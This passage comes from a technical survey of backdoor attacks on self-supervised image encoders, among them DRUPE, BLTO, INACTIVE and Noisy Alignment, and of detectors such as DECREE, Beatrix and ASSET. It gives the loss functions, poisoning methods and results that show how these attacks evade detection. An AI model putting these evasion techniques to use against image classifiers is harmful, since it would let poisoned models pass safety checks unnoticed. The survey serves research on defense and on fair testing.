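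### Hiding triggered embeddings among clean ones

DECREE and the density filters rely on triggered images having embeddings that are close together. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, by Tao, Wang and colleagues, found that BadEncoder also moves these embeddings away from those of clean images. The distance between the clean and triggered groups was 14 times the distance between two random groups of clean images.

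Their own attack, DRUPE, also alters a finished encoder, but it adds two aims to BadEncoder's. The first is to move the triggered embeddings in among the clean ones by lowering

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \frac{W(\text{clean},\, \text{triggered})}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $W$ is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which SSLDefender uses for unlearning, and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ measures the spread of the clean embeddings. Without the denominator, the encoder could shrink the distance by squeezing all its embeddings together, which would make it less useful for ordinary images.

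DRUPE also spreads the triggered pictures out, whereas BadEncoder pulls them all toward the same few reference pictures. DRUPE makes many altered copies of each reference, pulls every triggered picture toward the nearest copy, and pushes the triggered pictures away from one another.

The table gives averages over nine combinations of pretraining and downstream data, all with SimCLR. The last column is $L_{\text{diff}}$.

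| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Average similarity of triggered pictures | Distance from clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 81.3% | 99.0% | 0.96 | 12.3 |
| DRUPE | 80.5% | 97.7% | 0.39 | 0.8 |

Clean pictures had an average similarity of about 0.3, so DRUPE's triggered pictures look almost ordinary by this measure. DECREE detected all ten encoders attacked with BadEncoder and none of the ten attacked with DRUPE. The accuracy of Beatrix, which looks for unusual statistics in the embeddings, fell from 97.0% to 51.7%. When Tao and colleagues left out the terms that spread the pictures out, the average similarity rose to at least 0.98 and DECREE detected the attack every time.

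DECREE's own adaptive test had suggested that an attacker would have to sacrifice much more to evade detection, but that attack pulled all the triggered images toward the same target while also pushing them apart. DRUPE reduces this conflict by using many targets. The failure of one adaptive attack therefore does not show that others would fail.

On CLIP, DRUPE succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for BadEncoder. When the victim retrained the whole network for STL-10, its success rate fell from 96.7% to 48.6%. The attacker needs typical pictures of the target class, since using three unusual ones lowered the success rate to 68.2%.

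### Can a defender who knows DRUPE catch it?

Tao and colleagues also considered a defender who knows how DRUPE works. Triggered pictures with the same target reference may still cluster, so DECREE could work if all the pictures it used shared a reference. With three references and a random sample of 15 pictures, the chance is about $(1/3)^{14}$, or one in five million.

They then gave DECREE samples in which some of the pictures shared a reference. It caught nine of ten backdoored encoders when 80% of the pictures shared one, but only two when 60% did. The triggered embeddings evidently still form groups, which the low average similarity hides. If they formed three equally large, tight groups at right angles to one another, two random pictures would share a group a third of the time, so the average similarity would be 0.33. In one test, it was 0.34 with three references and 0.49 with two,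 close to what such groups would give. With five or ten references, it stayed at 0.35 instead of falling further, so tight groups can't be the whole explanation.

A scanner could search directly for a small pattern that moves every picture close to one of a few centres. Tao and colleagues tried a simpler method. They divided clean pictures into three clusters and ran DECREE on each, which gave an accuracy of 60%. But the pattern could move two pictures from the same cluster toward different references, so a search that adjusts the pattern and the groups together might do better.

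DRUPE does little to evade defenses that check whether an embedding matches its image. The embedding of a cat image containing the trigger may lie among clean embeddings, but it still doesn't describe a cat. In the 2026 tests, DEFUSE and BackdoorIDS, which uses masks, each detected about four in five of DRUPE's triggered images, though both did better against BadEncoder.

Scanning the downstream classifier works less well. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested a scanner called MMBD on five traffic-sign classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, with five runs for each. MMBD was right in 4% of runs, and an improved version was right in 60%. All five classifiers had backdoors, so the test could not measure false alarms.

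### Training a trigger against a simulated victim

Contrastive training can damage a backdoor in two ways. Cropping and blurring may destroy the trigger, and the loss pushes apart the encoder's representations of different pictures, including poisoned pictures that share a trigger. BLTO trains its trigger against a simulation of this process to make the trigger last longer.

BLTO trains a generator $g$, which adds the trigger, and a simulated victim encoder $f$ in turns. The generator's goal is

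$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f(t_1(g(x))),\, f(t_2(r))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is any picture, $r$ is a picture of the target class, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random alterations. Meanwhile, the simulated encoder trains on data poisoned with the current trigger, so the generator learns triggers that still resemble the target class after the encoder is trained.

The attacker has to run this simulation and collect pictures of the target class, but doesn't need to know the victim's training method. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* reports success rates of 91.3% against SimCLR, 94.8% against BYOL and 84.6% against SimSiam, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and SimSiam as the simulated method. Clean accuracy was about 90–91%, at most 1.1 points below that of a clean encoder. Without the simulated training, success against SimSiam fell to 17.4%.

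BLTO also evaded most of the defenses tested in the paper, even though its objective has no term for evading them. Neural Cleanse and SSL-Cleanse gave anomaly indices of 1.34 and 1.56, below the threshold of 2, and DECREE's scores were above 0.1. Channel Lipschitzness pruning left the attack's success rate at 87.6%. I-BAU, an adversarial training method for labelled classifiers, lowered it to 56.9% but also reduced accuracy by about 10 points.

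ASSET found only 5.4% of the images poisoned by BLTO while flagging 32.2% of the clean ones. Discarding images at random would have worked better. This may be because BLTO's images are more normal than clean ones by ASSET's measure, or because the detector did not train properly. Running ASSET on CTRL in the same set-up would have helped show which explanation is right.

### How much of BLTO is a backdoor?

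The experiments on distillation left open whether BLTO's trigger also works on a clean encoder. In their work on Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues report that it does, with a success rate of 80% to 90% on CIFAR-10. The original BLTO paper reports about 10% for clean encoders but does not specify which trigger, if any, it used.

If Chen and colleagues are right, most of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 comes from an ordinary adversarial perturbation, a faint change that makes any good encoder represent a picture as if it belonged to the target class. Removing poisoned pictures or repairing the weights wouldn't remove that effect. Their account would also explain why BLTO seems to survive distillation. The original paper reports that the success rate was still 81.1% after distillation on the whole clean training set, about what Chen and colleagues would expect from a clean encoder.

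On ImageNet-100, more of the effect seems to come from the poisoning, but the attack was much weaker in the re-test. The last column corrects for the success rate on a clean encoder, apparently by subtracting it.

| Training method | Original test, 1% poisoned | Re-test, 0.5% poisoned | Re-test, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 96.5% | 51.0% | 33.8% |
| BYOL | 99.8% | 77.6% | 47.1% |
| SimSiam | 98.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |

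The lower poison rate may explain part of the drop, and the temperature in the training loss could also matter. In one of the original experiments with SimCLR, BLTO's success rate was 81.9% at a temperature of 0.8, but only 26.8% at 0.5 and 12.2% at 0.2, while clean accuracy stayed near 90%. A low temperature makes training push different images apart more strongly, so these results fit the designers' account of what damages a backdoor.

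Lowering the temperature would then be a defense with almost no downside. But the attack seems to have been strong in another experiment in the same paper that also used a temperature of 0.2, so somebody should repeat the comparison before relying on it.

### A faint trigger that training has not taught the encoder to ignore

PatchSearch and TrojanDec rely on the trigger being a patch. A faint trigger spread over the whole picture avoids them, but such triggers often fail against encoders. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that slightly warping the picture, with BadEncoder's training, succeeded only 10.9% of the time, while CTRL's colour ripple succeeded 29.3% of the time.

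Their explanation is that pretraining teaches the encoder to ignore colour changes and other small alterations, and many faint triggers resemble these. They prove that a backdoor would be impossible in the ideal case where an encoder gives every altered version of a picture the same embedding, because a trigger that is itself one of those alterations can't change the embedding.

Real encoders ignore alterations only approximately, and an attacker who controls the weights can weaken this behaviour. The proof may therefore explain why such triggers are hard to plant, but it doesn't rule them out in practice.

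Zhang and colleagues' attack, INACTIVE, trains a network to add the trigger while it alters the encoder. The trigger network lowers

$$L = L_{\text{stealth}} + \alpha L_{\text{separate}} + \beta L_{\text{target}}$$

$L_{\text{stealth}}$ keeps a triggered image close to the original. $L_{\text{separate}}$ makes its colours differ from those of the ordinary augmented versions, and $L_{\text{target}}$ moves its embedding toward the target class. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the three terms.

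For encoders pretrained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, INACTIVE's success rate averaged 99.1%. Clean accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 73.0% for clean encoders. On an ImageNet encoder, the success rate averaged 98.7% with no loss of accuracy. The trigger's reported signal-to-noise ratio on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a typical change of about 4 steps out of 255 in each colour value.

The attacker has to control the training and know which image augmentations the encoder's pretraining used. The trigger is a computed change to a digital image, so it probably can't be a sticker on a real road sign.

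DECREE gave INACTIVE's encoders scores between 0.15 and 0.39, so it flagged none of them. Zhang and colleagues credit both the invisible trigger and the stealth loss, which also narrows the gap between clean and triggered embeddings. The stealth loss may matter more, since a faint trigger over the whole picture wasn't enough for the early version of Liu and Zhang's attack to escape DECREE.

Beatrix clearly failed against this attack. It found none of 500 triggered images with a CIFAR-10 encoder and 5 of 500 with an STL-10 encoder. For BadEncoder, it had found 499 and 458, respectively.

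The ASSET test is much less informative. INACTIVE leaves no poisoned pretraining data for ASSET to search, so Zhang and colleagues created some by adding the trigger to CIFAR-10 at what they call a 100% poisoning rate. ASSET assumes that at most half of the dataset is poisoned, so its 7.1% recall is weak evidence of how well it would work in its intended use.

### Combining two scenes in one poisoned picture

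Noisy Alignment leaves the weights alone and changes how the attacker composes poisoned pictures. Chen and colleagues wanted to know why data poisoning usually works less well than BadEncoder. Let $u$ be the embedding of a target picture, with length 1, and $v$ the embedding of a triggered panda. They split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \cos(v, u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

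If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $v_\perp$ has length 0.87, the similarity is 0.5. Halving $v_\perp$ raises the similarity to 0.75 without changing $\alpha$. BadEncoder's training both increases $\alpha$ and shrinks $v_\perp$, which contains the panda's features. In older poisoning attacks, the trigger appears only on pictures of the target class, so the encoder never learns to discard the panda's features.

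Noisy Alignment uses composite pictures. When one random crop of a composite shows the target class and the other shows the trigger on an unrelated scene, training treats the two crops as views of the same picture. The encoder can match them only by giving less weight to the unrelated scene.

The table shows results on ImageNet-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy is for Noisy Alignment.

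| Training method | Clean accuracy | Success rate, patch attack on one class | Success rate, Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 68.3% | 50.9% | 84.8% |
| BYOL | 79.2% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| SimSiam | 66.5% | 51.2% | 97.1% |
| SimCLR | 70.1% | 33.9% | 64.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the success rate was between 72.6% and 85.6%. The paper gives the poison rate for this dataset as 0.5%, but also reports about 2,500 poisoned pictures, which would be 5%. The attacker needs pictures of the target class and of other scenes, but no access to the training process.

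PatchSearch largely failed against this attack, and SSL-Cleanse didn't detect it on CIFAR-10. Other detectors did detect it on CIFAR-10, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.99 for Beatrix and 0.96 for DECREE, and SCAn identified the target class every time. On ImageNet-100, SCAn never identified the target class, and DECREE's area under the curve fell to 0.31.

DECREE's poor result for Noisy Alignment may come from how Chen and colleagues adapted the scanner. In their tests, its area under the curve was only 0.52 for BadEncoder on ImageNet-100, although Feng and colleagues' scans had detected BadEncoder in every ImageNet encoder. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that attacks on larger images are harder to detect.

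### Larger crops as a counter-defense

Chen and colleagues also describe a defense that stops their attack. Noisy Alignment needs one crop to show the trigger and the other to show the target class. This happens often because ordinary crops can cover as little as 20% of the picture. If every crop covers at least 80%, both crops contain much of both halves, and training can no longer pair the trigger alone with the target class.

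| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 66.1% | 82.3% |
| Crops cover at least 80% of the picture | 42.9% | 0.5% |
| No random cropping | 36.1% | 0.9% |

This supports their explanation of the attack, but few defenders would give up 23 points of accuracy. Each scene fills half of the composite, so a crop that covers more than half of the picture can't lie entirely inside one scene. A minimum crop size of 55% or 60% might therefore weaken the attack with a smaller loss of accuracy, but the published results only cover a minimum of 80% and no cropping at all.

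Distillation on clean images also lowered the success rate below 1%, again with a large loss of accuracy. The Platonic Defense avoids retraining the encoder but requires trustworthy reference encoders.

### What a fair test requires

A fair adaptive test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defense and lets them train against it. It should vary how hard the attacker tries to evade detection, and report the detection rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy at each setting. One failed attempt to evade a defense isn't enough to show that the defense is robust, as DRUPE showed for DECREE.

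Before testing a new attack against a defense, researchers should also check that the defense catches an older attack with the same data and encoder. Tao and colleagues did this, using BadEncoder as the older attack. DECREE failed this check in the ImageNet-100 tests of Noisy Alignment.

Researchers should also match the attack to the defense. They should test a training-data filter against an attack that poisons training data, and test an encoder scanner on encoders rather than single images. They should try the trigger on a clean encoder too, because if it works there, a successful repair can look like a failure.

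Many attackers test older defenses with default settings, while a real defender could adjust them. The BLTO paper instead tested channel Lipschitzness pruning at a wide range of cutoffs and found that the attack mostly stayed strong as long as clean accuracy was above 80%. Tao and colleagues went further by testing defenders who knew how DRUPE worked. But they used only ten backdoored encoders for each test, and a scanner that catches a quarter of such encoders would miss all ten about 6% of the time.

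Defenders' adaptive tests tend to be narrow. MIMIC's designers tried an attack that succeeded only a third of the time even without a defense. ASSET's adaptive test used supervised training. Chen and colleagues describe DEFUSE as robust to attackers who know the whole system, but their adaptive tests altered the input images and the generator's training data, not the encoder.

An attacker who controls the weights could train the encoder to evade the detector. To evade DEFUSE, the embedding of a triggered cat image would have to lead the classifier to label it "banana" while the generator still produces a cat. Huang and colleagues base BackdoorIDS on the idea that a trigger leaves the rest of the picture almost no influence on the embedding, so to evade it, the embedding would have to retain some information about the cat. Both goals conflict to some extent with a successful attack, and a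 fair test would measure how much success the attacker has to give up.
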